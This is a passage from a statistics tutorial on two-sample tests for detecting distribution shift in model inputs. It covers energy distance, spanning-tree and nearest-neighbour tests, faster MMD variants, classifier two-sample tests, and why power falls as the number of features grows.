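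For a single feature, the energy distance is twice the area under the squared gap between the cumulative curves. For the lender's customers, the distance is 0.133 years for shift A, in which 5% of customers move from their 20s to their 50s, and 0.033 years for shift B, in which they move only to their 30s. It distinguishes the two shifts, as the Wasserstein-1 distance does, but is much less sensitive to a single outlier. If one customer in 1,000 has an age of 999 instead of 39, the energy distance is only about 0.002 years, whereas the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.96 years.

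The energy distance is a convenient default because it doesn't require choosing a bandwidth. But this also means the analyst can't adjust it to look for differences on a particular scale, such as the rounding of tips.

### Counting links between neighbours

Graph-based tests link cases that are close together and count how many links join the two samples. Jerome Friedman and Lawrence Rafsky proposed the best-known version in 1979. It uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the network of lines that connects all the cases with the smallest total length. The test has four steps:

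1. Pool the two samples and compute the distance between every pair of cases.
2. Build the minimum spanning tree, ignoring the sample labels.
3. Count the lines that join a reference case to a current case.
4. Shuffle the labels many times, count again, and reject if the real count is unusually low.

For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, the tree joins each point to the next. With the real labels, only the line from 1 to 2 crosses between the samples. The other two splits have two and three crossing lines, so the p-value is again 1/3. If nothing has changed, the expected number of crossing lines for samples of m and n cases is 2mn/(m + n), which is 100 of the tree's 199 lines when each sample has 100 cases.

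Each shuffle takes little computation because it only reassigns the labels on the same tree. Friedman and Rafsky's original test instead takes its threshold from a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate. When Gretton and colleagues used that test at the 0.05 level on protein data, it rejected the null hypothesis in 9.7% of comparisons where nothing had changed.

Nearest-neighbour tests work similarly. For each case, the analyst finds the closest few cases in the pooled data and records what share of them come from the same sample. Chari and Pachter used this measure to compare mouse embryos, though without a test. If there is no shift, the expected share depends on the sample sizes. With 100 cases in each sample, it is 99/199, or about 50%. With 10,000 reference cases and 100 current ones, about 1% of a current case's neighbours should be current, so a share of 5% could indicate a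 shift.

Paul Rosenbaum's 2005 test divides the pooled cases into pairs so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then counts the pairs that contain one case from each sample. Under the null hypothesis, the exact distribution of this count is known whatever P is, so the analyst doesn't need to shuffle. But the time needed to find the best pairing grows with the cube of the number of cases.

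None of these tests use the lengths of the links once the links are in place. This makes the tests robust to outliers but discards information that MMD and the energy distance use. Repeated values are also a weakness because when many distances are equal, there are many minimum spanning trees, and the count depends on which one the software chooses. That might explain an odd result in Gretton and colleagues, where the tree test missed more differences between forest measurements as the samples grew.

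### Making MMD faster

MMD compares every case with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of cases. Two samples of 10,000 cases each form about 200 million pairs. Two samples of 100,000 form about 20 billion, and storing their similarities would take about 160 gigabytes. With 200 shuffles, the analyst has to compute the statistic 201 times but can reuse stored similarities.

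The simplest remedy is to use fewer pairs. Gretton and colleagues proposed a linear-time version that takes two reference cases and two current cases at a time, computes MMD² for each group of four, and averages the results. It uses each case only once and needs almost no memory. It also needs no shuffles, because the average has a normal distribution under the null hypothesis. However, it has much less power. For n cases in each sample, its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is √(n − 1) times that of the full estimate. With 100 cases in each sample, it would detect the change in correlation only a little more than half the time.

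A compromise is to divide the data into larger blocks and average the MMD² of each block. But Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) point out in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* that such tests have less power than the full test, and that the gap grows with sample size.

**Random Fourier features** keep all the cases but approximate the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, the software draws R random vectors ω from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ. For each case x and each vector ω, it computes cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), where ω·x is a weighted sum of the features. It averages each of these values within each sample, then sums the squared differences between the two samples' averages and divides by R to estimate MMD². For 200,000 cases and 450 random vectors, this takes 180 million cosines and sines instead of 20 billion similarities.

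Choi and Kim proved that with any fixed number of random vectors, some shifts remain almost undetectable however much data the analyst collects. The test uses each vector to compare the two distributions at one frequency, and distributions can differ while agreeing at every frequency the analyst is likely to draw. If the number of vectors grows with the sample size, even very slowly, the test will eventually detect any fixed shift. Choi and Kim also showed that, for sufficiently smooth distributions, the approximation can match the full test's best guarantee on power in less than quadratic time.

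The **Nyström approximation** selects a few cases as *landmarks* and describes every other case by its similarity to them. The software adjusts these similarities for how similar the landmarks are to one another, averages them over each sample and measures the distance between the two averages. In *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2026) choose the landmarks from the pooled data. Choosing them separately from each sample would treat the real labelling differently from the shuffled ones and undermine the permutation test. They favour landmarks with high *leverage scores*, which measure how much a case adds to what the others represent.

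Chatalic and colleagues tried the Nyström test on simulated particle collisions, mixing events that produce new particles into ordinary ones. The share of these events was 5% in one dataset, which had 8 features, and 20% in another, which had 14. The test had about as much power as random Fourier features for the same computing time. On samples small enough for the exact MMD test, the approximation caused no visible loss of power. For most large datasets, either method looks like a better choice than the linear-time version.

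### Tests that need no shuffling

The analyst can also avoid shuffling by using a statistic that follows a normal distribution when P equals Q. The *cross-MMD* of Shekhar and colleagues splits each sample in half and uses only similarities between cases in different halves. The analyst divides the result by an estimate of its standard deviation and rejects the hypothesis that P equals Q at the 0.05 level if the ratio exceeds 1.645. The test uses half the pairs, which makes the random variation about √2 times as large. Shekhar and colleagues describe the loss of power as a factor of about √2, in return for a test that runs hundreds of times faster than one with shuffles.

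Chatterjee and Ramdas avoid splitting the data with their *martingale MMD*. They arrange the cases in pairs, one from each sample, and compare each pair only with the pairs before it. If P equals Q, each new comparison averages zero whatever the earlier cases were. This property defines a martingale difference sequence, and the average of many such terms is roughly normal. The statistic is

T = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/i) Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ h(i, j)

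where h(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ). The analyst divides T by its estimated standard deviation and again compares the result with 1.645.

In simulations with 10 to 100 features, the martingale test had slightly less power than the full test with 200 shuffles, about as much as cross-MMD, and more than the linear and block versions. It still takes quadratic time, but the statistic is computed only once. The result depends on the order of the cases, so the analyst should fix the order before looking at any results. The false positive rate is guaranteed only for large samples, and the proof doesn't cover a bandwidth chosen from the same data. The experiments all used the median heuristic, and the statistic's distribution still stayed close to normal. For a few hundred cases, shuffling is fast and has a stronger guarantee, so there is little reason to avoid it.

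### Distances, units and categories

All these tests assume that cases are independent, and repeated records of the same customer break this assumption. If the 100 current cases are 20 customers recorded five times each, each record's nearest neighbour is likely to be another record of the same customer in the same sample, so a test can reject even though the population hasn't changed.

The tests also depend entirely on the distance between cases. Suppose a lender records age in years and income in dollars, and incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000. The median distance between customers is then about 19,000, nearly all of it due to income. An age difference of 30 years lowers the similarity of two customers by about one part in a million, so the tests would miss any realistic change in age.

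Standardising the features fixes this. In a permutation test, the simplest option is to use the means and standard deviations of the pooled data, because they don't depend on the labels, whereas the analyst would have to recompute those of the reference sample after every shuffle. Standardising gives every feature the same spread, however much it matters to the model. If 5 features matter and 95 do not, the distance will mostly reflect the 95.

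Numbering categories imposes an arbitrary order, so analysts usually give each category its own 0/1 feature instead. Any two different occupations are then √2 apart. If the other features are standardised, a difference in occupation counts as much as a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations in income, and the analyst has to decide whether that is sensible.

Gretton and colleagues show that for a single categorical feature coded this way, with the product of the 0/1 features as the kernel, MMD² equals Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in P and Q. Like total variation, MMD² gives no extra weight to changes in rare categories. The chi-squared test does, so it is worth running separately on features where rare categories matter.

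## Can a trained classifier serve as the test?

MMD, the energy distance and graph-based tests depend on a distance between cases that the analyst chooses in advance. A classifier can instead learn from the data which features, and which combinations of them, separate the two samples. If it can tell new reference cases from new current cases more often than guessing would, P and Q differ. Jerome Friedman proposed using classifiers for two-sample testing in 2003. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, reduced the idea to a short recipe, the *classifier two-sample test*. Practitioners also call it "adversarial validation", the name Singh uses. For samples of equal size, it has five steps:

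1. Label every reference case 0 and every current case 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pooled cases and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Use it to label the held-out cases, and count how many labels are correct.
5. Compare the count with chance. If P equals Q, the number correct follows a binomial distribution with probability ½, like the number of heads in tosses of a fair coin.

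Suppose the classifier classifies 116 of 200 held-out cases correctly, or 58%. A fair coin gives at least 116 heads in 200 tosses about 1.4% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.014 and the test rejects at the 0.05 level. The same accuracy on 50 cases gives a p-value of about 0.16.

If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power with n held-out cases is roughly

Φ((ε√n − z/2)/√(¼ − ε²))

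where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution and z is 1.645 at the 0.05 level. For a true accuracy of 58%, this gives 73% with 200 held-out cases and 30% with 50 (the exact figures are a few points lower). Holding out more cases raises n but leaves fewer for training, which usually lowers ε.

### Why the classifier can't score its own training data

A flexible classifier can memorise its training cases. One that copies the label of the nearest training case gets every training case right, because each case is its own nearest neighbour. Even a linear rule can fit the training cases perfectly by chance. If coin tosses decide the labels of 200 cases with 100 continuous features, a counting theorem of Thomas Cover implies that some linear rule separates the two labels perfectly about 56% of the time. A binomial test on the training cases would then give a tiny p-value although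 nothing had shifted. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) calls this reuse of the training cases "double dipping".

A permutation test can replace the binomial formula in two ways. The faster way is to train the classifier once and shuffle only the labels of the held-out cases. The slower way is to shuffle all the labels and repeat the training and scoring each time. Both are valid, and the slower way stays valid even when scoring the training data, because the classifier memorises the shuffled labels as easily as the real ones.

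Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, guessed that this use of the training data would still have less power than splitting. In the expanded version, *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) found that splitting did slightly better in simulations with 200 features and 200 cases per sample, but that scoring the training data tended to do better with few features or small samples.

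### What the accuracy says about the size of a shift

Any classifier divides the possible inputs into a set S that it labels "current" and a remainder that it labels "reference". With equal-sized samples, its expected accuracy on new cases is

½ Q(S) + ½ (1 − P(S)) = ½ + ½ (Q(S) − P(S))

The largest possible value of Q(S) − P(S) is the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ TV. A classifier reaches it by labelling a case "current" when its density is higher under Q than under P.

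The quantity 2 × accuracy − 1 estimates the total variation. For 116 correct out of 200, the estimate is 0.16. The 95% lower confidence limit for the accuracy is about 0.52, so the total variation is probably at least 0.04. There is no matching upper limit, because a better classifier might have found a larger difference. This estimate therefore tends to be too low, unlike binned estimates, which tend to be too high when little has changed.

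The choice of classifier matters a lot when the correlation between the two standard normal features changes from +0.8 to −0.8. The best rule labels a case "reference" when both features have the same sign. It is right 79.5% of the time, so fifty held-out cases would almost always be enough to detect the shift. Fisher's linear classifier relies on a difference in averages, and the averages don't change here, so its accuracy would stay near 50% however many cases it had.

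In shift A, where 5% of customers move from their 20s to their 50s, the total variation is 0.05 and no classifier can exceed 52.5% accuracy. Even with the best classifier, the binomial test needs about 2,500 held-out cases for 80% power, plus the training cases. A chi-squared test on the four age groups needs about 2,200 cases in total.

A classifier can provide strong evidence of shift even when its accuracy is close to ½. Suppose 2% of current customers have an occupation that nobody in the reference population has, and the classifier labels only those customers "current". With 400 held-out cases from each sample, it would typically get 408 of 800 right, which is 51% and has a binomial p-value of 0.30. But all eight cases labelled "current" are current, and shuffling the held-out labels would produce that result only about 0.4% of the time. The binomial p-value is too large here because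 it doesn't account for how rarely the classifier predicts "current".

Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing via classification*, conclude from cases like this that an analyst who wants power should look for a set S that separates P from Q well and is also either small or nearly everything. Training a classifier for accuracy optimizes for something slightly different.

### How much power the method gives up

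The most exact result is for two normal distributions with the same covariances and different averages. Kim and colleagues let the number of features grow in proportion to the number of cases and compared Fisher's classifier with Hotelling's test, the standard test for a difference in averages across several features. When the covariances are known, Hotelling's test has the best achievable worst-case power. The required sample size depends on the number of features and the size of the shift in the same way for both tests, but the classifier test needs at least √π (about 1.77) times as many cases. In samples where Hotelling's test has 80% power, the classifier test has about 40%.

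The loss has two sources. With an even split, using half the data for training multiplies the signal by 1/√2, or 0.71. Reducing each score to right or wrong multiplies it by a further √(2/π), or 0.80. A statistic that uses the ranking of the scores avoids most of the second loss, which would lower the requirement to roughly 1.45 times as many cases. An even split is best in this setting, but holding out 30% instead of 50% requires only about 9% more data.

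Gerber and colleagues prove that accuracy tests also reach the best rate, up to constants, for smooth densities and several other broad families. For categorical data, their classifier simply labels a category "current" if it was more common in the current half of the training data. A suitable classifier therefore exists for each family, but a random forest or neural network with default settings may not be one.

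Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on different topics, using a small neural network and between 138 and 394 held-out papers. At the 0.01 level, the network detected every difference in 500 trials, while MMD detected between 88% and 100%, depending on the topics. However, Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, point out that half the data for MMD was also set aside in these experiments, to tune the kernel. With the median heuristic, all the data could have been used for the test.

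Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when the analyst can say what kind of change matters and a powerful test for it exists. They recommend a classifier when the possible changes are hard to specify and the data are plentiful and structured, like photographs.

### Getting the lost half back

Using a random forest avoids the need to split the data into training and test sets. Each of its decision trees is trained on a random resample that leaves out about a third of the cases. Hediger and colleagues score each case using only the trees that weren't trained on it, so every case is used for both training and testing. Because these scores depend on one another, the binomial formula doesn't apply. Instead, the analyst repeatedly shuffles all the labels and grows a new forest each time. In their simulations, this method had substantially more power than an ordinary split.

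Another option is to swap the two parts, so that each is used once for training and once for scoring, and combine the results. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* shows that this is valid if the training procedure is stable, which roughly means that changing one training case hardly changes the classifier. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) repeats the random split many times and combines the p-values with methods that allow for their dependence. Reporting only the smallest p-value from ten splits would raise the false positive rate.

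A trained classifier doesn't help much when the current sample is tiny. With 30 current cases, an even split leaves 15 for training and 15 for testing, and *LOTTERY* (2026) points out that a larger reference sample can't fix that.

### Unequal samples, and accuracy or AUC

Suppose the held-out part has 900 reference cases and 100 current ones. Labelling everything "reference" is right 90% of the time, so a test that compares accuracy with ½ would always reject. Comparing with 90% instead can miss a shift, because a classifier trained for overall accuracy labels a case "current" only where current cases outnumber reference cases, which requires Q's density to be more than nine times P's. In shift A the ratio never exceeds 1.2, so the most accurate classifier labels every case "reference" and scores 90%, the same as if nothing had changed. Hediger and colleagues prove that with unequal samples,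 no test based on this classifier's labels can detect every shift, even with unlimited data.

Their remedy is to label a case "current" when its score exceeds the share of current cases in the training data (0.1 here) rather than 0.5. The analyst then averages the accuracy on reference cases and the accuracy on current cases. Random guessing gives an expected average of ½ whatever the sample sizes, and the best possible average is again ½ + ½ TV.

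The AUC (also called AUROC) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen current case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen reference case, so it too equals ½ when P equals Q. In that case, with 100 held-out cases from each sample, its standard deviation is about 0.04. AutoGluon, an open-source machine-learning library, uses AUC by default in its covariate shift detector, which holds out 30% of the cases and shuffles their labels 1,000 times. AUC is the better default for detection, but accuracy translates more directly into the size of a shift. For example, when the total variation is 0.05, the AUC of the best possible scores can be anywhere from 0.525 to 0.549.

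### Records and fields that give the answer away

The test assumes that the held-out cases are independent of the training cases. Repeated records of the same customer break this assumption, as they do for the distance-based tests. If the analyst splits the records at random, a classifier can learn to recognise individual customers and score far above ½. The analyst should put all of a customer's records in either the training set or the held-out set, and shuffle the labels of whole customers.

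Exact copies across the two samples can instead push accuracy well below ½. If the same unchanged customer appears in both, a nearest-neighbour classifier may match the held-out record to its copy in the training part, which has the other sample's label, and so predict the wrong sample.

A classifier can separate the samples perfectly using only a timestamp or a running record number, but this reveals nothing of interest. Business codes can cause the same problem. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares sales records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and reports a KS distance of 1, the maximum, for the product code and four kinds of customer code. A classifier could reach 100% accuracy using any one of these codes. The codes did change, so this isn't a false positive, but it doesn't show whether the new customers resemble the old ones.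 Dropping every field that the monitored model doesn't use is a sensible first step.

Images can differ in less obvious ways. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs with computer-generated ones, every test separated them almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked, because the generator had left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. They then compared features from a network trained on natural photographs, so that the result depended more on differences people would notice.

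### Text and prompts

With text, analysts usually convert each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed by a language model, and train a simple classifier on these embeddings. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses logistic regression or a small neural network to separate reference embeddings from recent ones, and tracks the held-out AUC over time. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) instead trains a very small GPT-2 language model from scratch on the text itself, because a classifier that only counts words can't detect changes in grammar or style.

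Large-sample formulas are not always reliable on embeddings. *ASK-NN* (2026) applies a related nearest-neighbour test to human-written and machine-written texts. The test's false positive rate could stray from the chosen level when the threshold came from a large-sample formula, but stayed close to it when the threshold came from shuffling the labels.

Chatbot prompts may be related records, because one person may send many similar ones. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses internet addresses as stand-ins for users in a collection of a million real queries. The paper measures shift with other scores, but an analyst training a classifier could use the same addresses to keep each user's prompts in the same part of the data split.

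High accuracy on prompts may also depend more on their source than on their meaning. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train detectors of malicious prompts on the internal activations of language models. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and 28% to 44% of the detectors' most important features were tied to particular datasets.

### Using the classifier to describe a shift

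After a rejection, the analyst can look at the held-out cases with the most extreme scores. If the samples are equal in size and the scores are accurate probabilities, a case with score s is s/(1 − s) times as common in the current population as in the reference population, so a case with a score of 0.8 is four times as common. Reading twenty cases with scores near 1 is often the fastest way to find a new product or a broken sensor.

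Feature importances show which inputs the classifier relied on. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, their network relied mostly on the eyebrows, smile lines and lips. But some feature always ranks highest, even when P equals Q, so Hediger and colleagues record the highest importance of any feature after each shuffle. They call a feature's importance on the unshuffled data significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. AutoGluon applies a cut-off of 0.01 to each feature separately, so with hundreds of features a few may pass by chance.

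Hediger and colleagues tried their threshold on samples of 300 cases with five features. When two of the features became correlated at 0.8, the test rejected and both features passed the threshold, although neither feature's individual distribution had changed. When all five became correlated at 0.4, the test again rejected but no feature passed, because the change was spread evenly over them.

Importances can also mislead when features are correlated. If incomes and rents both rise, a forest may assign most of the importance to either one. If one feature separates the samples perfectly, the classifier can ignore the others, which hides any other shifts. As an exploratory step, removing the top feature and rerunning the test can expose them. Even a correct list of changed features doesn't explain why they changed. Recorded incomes could rise because applicants are richer, a new branch has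 opened or the form now asks for household income, and the importance scores would be the same in all three cases.

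## Why do tests weaken as the number of features grows?

Suppose a model uses 1,000 features and only one shifts. A test that compares whole cases measures distances across all 1,000 features, so the 999 unchanged ones add random variation to every distance but no evidence of the shift. The same test might detect this shift almost every time if the model had only ten features.

### How unchanged features hide a shift

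The squared distance between two independent cases with d standard normal features has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). With 1,000 features, the mean is 2,000 and the standard deviation is about 89. If one feature rises by one standard deviation in the current population, the average squared distance between a reference case and a current case rises from 2,000 to 2,001.

Averaging over many pairs of cases reduces the noise. A test can subtract the average squared distance within the samples from the average squared distance between them. With 100 cases in each sample and d features, the standard deviation of this difference due to chance is √(8d)/100. That is only 0.09 for ten features but 0.89 for 1,000, almost as large as the shift of 1.

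MMD, which averages a similarity score over pairs of cases, follows the same pattern. The table gives approximate figures for this shift, with 100 cases per sample, a significance level of 0.05 and a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance. The last column gives the figures for separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction.

| Features | MMD² | Standard deviation by chance | Power of MMD | Power of KS tests |
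|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.0027 | over 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.0030 | 0.00086 | 90% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00027 | 30% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.000030 | 0.000086 | 10% | 64% |

The KS tests lose less power because each one compares a single feature. Adding features affects them only through the Bonferroni correction, which raises the KS distance needed to detect a shift from 0.24 with ten features to 0.36 with 10,000.

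### What makes a comparison across dimensions fair

Tests based on MMD can lose power as the number of features grows because MMD² may shrink faster than the error in estimating it, as Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. In the table, MMD² falls almost 1,000-fold between 10 and 10,000 features, while the standard deviation falls about 30-fold. Many researchers had believed that MMD and the energy distance work well with any number of features, partly because of a guarantee from Gretton and colleagues that the error in estimating MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many features there are.

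The other reason was the choice of examples. Researchers studying the effect of dimension have to decide how the shift changes as they add features. Reddi and colleagues call a comparison "fair" if the KL divergence between the two distributions stays constant. For normal distributions with uncorrelated features of variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared length of the shift in the mean. Moving the mean by (1, 0, …, 0) therefore keeps the divergence at ½ however many features there are, while moving it by (1, 1, …, 1) raises the divergence to d/2 for d features, so each added feature provides as much new evidence as the first.

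Gretton and colleagues had used the second kind of shift and found that power fell only slowly as the number of features grew. Another 2012 paper led by Gretton used the first kind in its appendix and found that power fell fast. Neither paper gave a reason for its choice of shift.

In their simulations, Reddi and colleagues kept the KL divergence constant as the number of features grew, and tried bandwidths from far below the median distance to far above it. Power fell at every bandwidth, both when one feature's mean moved by 1 and when one feature's variance was 4 instead of 1. The median heuristic gave the highest power for the shift in the mean.

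They also tried features with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Power fell again, but bandwidths proportional to d or d² did better than the √d they attribute to the median heuristic. This criticism of the heuristic seems mistaken, because the kernel in their proof adds up absolute differences across features, and the median of those sums grows in proportion to d, the rate they find best.

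When the KL divergence is constant, an analyst who knew exactly which shift to look for would have the same power however many features there are. Without that knowledge, the analyst has to search in more directions as features are added, so some loss of power is unavoidable. For uncorrelated features with equal variances, MMD with a wide bandwidth uses almost the same statistic as Hotelling's test, and no test has higher worst-case power than Hotelling's when the covariances are known. So the kernel doesn't cause the decline in the table, and the KS tests do better only because the whole shift is in one feature.

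The ranking of the tests reverses when the shift is spread across many features. If all 1,000 features rise by 0.05 standard deviations, MMD detects the change about 84% of the time, while separate tests of each feature's average, with a Bonferroni correction, detect it about 11% of the time.

Zhang and Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics*, designed a test for analysts who don't know whether to expect many small changes or a few large ones. They compute a statistic for each feature from the ranks of its values. The sum of these statistics picks up many small changes and the maximum picks up a few large ones, so they combine the p-values from both into one. Their guarantees cover only changes in the features' marginal distributions.

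### Changes that distance-based tests stop detecting

Given enough cases, MMD with a characteristic kernel is guaranteed to detect any fixed difference, but this guarantee is much less useful when there are many features and few cases. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) proves that the energy distance and MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel then respond mainly to changes in the features' means and variances.

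The test weakens because the distances between points all become nearly equal as the number of features grows. The kernel converts each squared distance into a similarity along a smooth curve, which is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. The test therefore effectively compares average squared distances, which depend only on means and variances.

The result uses two totals over all features: the sum of the squared differences in means, and the size of the summed differences in variance. With m reference cases, n current cases and d features:

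- If either total grows in proportion to d, power approaches 1 as features are added.
- If both totals are much smaller than √(d/(nm)), the tests lose much of their power when the sample sizes are fixed. If the samples grow, but far more slowly than d, power falls to the significance level or below.

Differences in variance can cancel. If half of the features gain 0.5 in variance and the other half lose 0.5, the total difference in variance is zero, although every feature has changed. *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026), which proposes tests based on reshuffling cases so that none keeps its place, includes a similar example with two normal distributions that have the same means and the same average variance but differ in every feature. The power of the new tests remained unsatisfactory in this example as features were added.

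Changes in correlation also become harder to detect as features are added. With only two features, MMD easily detected the earlier change in correlation from +0.8 to −0.8. Suppose the data also contain unchanged, independent features, and each sample has 100 cases. With ten features in total and the median bandwidth, MMD² is only 1.3 times the standard deviation it would have if there were no shift. With 100 features, it is 0.04 times that standard deviation, and the analyst would need about 6,700 cases in each sample to detect the change reliably.

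A more specific test would still detect the change. An analyst could compare all 4,950 pairwise correlations between the samples using Fisher's transformation, a standard method for normal features. With 100 cases per sample, the changed pair's correlation would differ by about 15 standard errors, while a Bonferroni correction requires 4.4.

Zhu and Shao instead recommend starting with an energy distance computed from L1 distances. The L1 distance between two cases is the sum of the absolute differences in their features. This energy distance equals the sum of the features' separate energy distances, so it responds to any change in a marginal distribution, including changes in shape. It is zero when only the correlations change. This is a clear disadvantage with two features, but with hundreds, the ordinary energy distance would hardly detect such a change anyway.

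To test this, Zhu and Shao simulated samples of 70 and 30 cases with 500 features. They replaced some normally distributed features with ones that were either −1 or 1 with equal probability, or with uniformly distributed ones, keeping each mean and variance the same. Only the L1 version gained power as they changed more features. They then used yes/no features and changed only how these depended on one another, for example by making every third feature depend on the two before it, and none of the tests did well.

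Another comparison used real recordings, with 10 to 60 drawn from each of two classes. The L1 version had the most power on earthquake records and on the electricity use of kettles and microwaves. All the tests had high power on the spectra of fruit purées.

The theory assumes that most features are only weakly related. For growing samples, it also requires far more features than the product of the two sample sizes, which is 10,000 for two samples of 100. Few models that use tables of customer data have close to that many features, but the example with correlations shows that tests start to weaken with far fewer.

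Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) reached a similar conclusion about the energy distance in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*. They proposed a distance that compares the joint distributions of small groups of features. This distance falls between the L1 version and the ordinary one, and could detect a change in the correlation between two features if the analyst had put them in the same group.

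### Wasserstein distance and its slices

With several features, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that cases can move to turn one sample into the other. Even if nothing has shifted, each case must move at least the distance to its nearest neighbour in the other sample.

If n cases are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube with sides of length r contains about n × rᵈ of them. That number is one when r = n^(−1/d), so this is roughly the distance from a case to its nearest neighbour. With three or more features, the error in estimating the Wasserstein distance shrinks at about the same rate. Halving the error therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many cases, which is 1,024 times as many for 10 features and about 10³⁰ times as many for 100. For a single feature, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as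 many cases.

With 100 cases per sample and 1,000 standard normal features, the Wasserstein distance between two unshifted samples is above 40, although the true distance is zero. A permutation test accounts for this, because the shuffled samples are just as far apart. But raising one feature by one standard deviation increases the typical distance between a reference case and a current case by only about 0.01, which random variation easily hides.

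The *sliced* Wasserstein distance avoids the slow convergence. The software draws a random direction, uses it to reduce each case to a weighted sum of its features, and computes the ordinary one-feature distance between the two sets of sums. It repeats this for many directions and averages the distances. The error of each slice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, regardless of the number of features. The average over all possible directions is still zero only when P equals Q.

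Projecting the data onto a random direction weakens the signal because the direction spreads its weight over all the features. If one of 1,000 features shifts by one standard deviation, the mean of the projected data moves by only 0.025 standard deviations on average. With 100 cases per sample, the difference between the two sample means varies by about 0.14 standard deviations through chance alone.

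The *max-sliced* distance uses the direction that separates the samples most. This can recover the signal, but with many features the search for that direction also finds chance separations, as in the leukaemia plots. The analyst therefore has to repeat the search after every shuffle or run it on separate data.

### Why no test is powerful against every change

Arnold Janssen proved in 2000 that, at any given sample size, a test can have high power only against a limited set of departures from the null hypothesis. Against nearly all others, its power is close to the significance level. He studied tests that compare one sample with a known distribution, and comparing two samples is no easier.

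A short calculation shows the idea. Suppose one feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the reference population, and its density in the current population is

q(x) = 1 + 0.4 cos(2πjx)

for some whole number j. This is a wave with j peaks. Each value of j gives a different shift, and all of them have the same total variation distance from the reference distribution, about 0.13. For any test at the 0.05 level with 100 current cases,

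Σⱼ (powerⱼ − 0.05)² ≤ 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.08¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 104

This holds even if the reference sample is unlimited. At 80% power, a single wave accounts for 0.75², or 0.56, of the total of 104. So no test can have 80% power against more than 185 of these waves, and real tests probably reach that power against far fewer. For all but about 42,000 values of j, a test's power is below 10%. The limit exists because the likelihood ratios for the different waves are uncorrelated when nothing has changed, and a single decision to reject or not can correlate strongly with only a few of them.

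Each feature beyond the first adds more ways the distribution can change, and each pair of features adds others, so a test has to divide its power among many more possible changes. To focus the test on fewer changes, the analyst can decide in advance which ones matter or use some of the data to find where the samples differ.

### Learning where to look

In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed training a neural network on part of the data to produce a kernel that makes MMD² large relative to its standard deviation. The analyst then runs an ordinary permutation test with that kernel on the remaining data.

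Other methods combine many kernels instead. MMDAgg, from Schrab and colleagues, runs MMD with several kernels and adjusts the thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at the chosen level. This protects against choosing one bad bandwidth. It probably won't stop power from falling as features are added if all the kernels use distances across every feature, since Reddi and colleagues found that power fell at every bandwidth.

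Adding kernels can also reduce power. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that some random subsets of five kernels did better than all 20 combined on BLOB, a standard two-dimensional dataset made of clusters. When they combined kernels in pairs, the best partner for one strong kernel was less powerful on its own than another candidate, but it captured information that differed more from what the strong kernel captured. A third candidate's information differed even more, but that kernel was so weak that it helped least.

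DUAL therefore learns a set of kernels that are both powerful and different from one another. If U is the list of MMD² estimates from the kernels and Σ is their covariance matrix when nothing has changed, its statistic is

n² Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ U

Dividing by the covariances avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly when several kernels are similar. The BLOB results support this reasoning, but BLOB has only two features, so they provide no evidence about high dimensions.

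Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, look for a few directions in which the samples differ. Their test has four steps:

1. Split the data in half.
2. On the first half, find the 1, 5 or 10 directions that give the largest Wasserstein distance between the samples, with a penalty for using many features.
3. Train a neural network on those directions to produce a score whose average differs as much as possible between the samples.
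4. On the second half, compare the average scores.

The test repeats this for nine combinations of settings and uses the largest standardised difference. Its threshold comes from a normal approximation, so it needs no shuffling.

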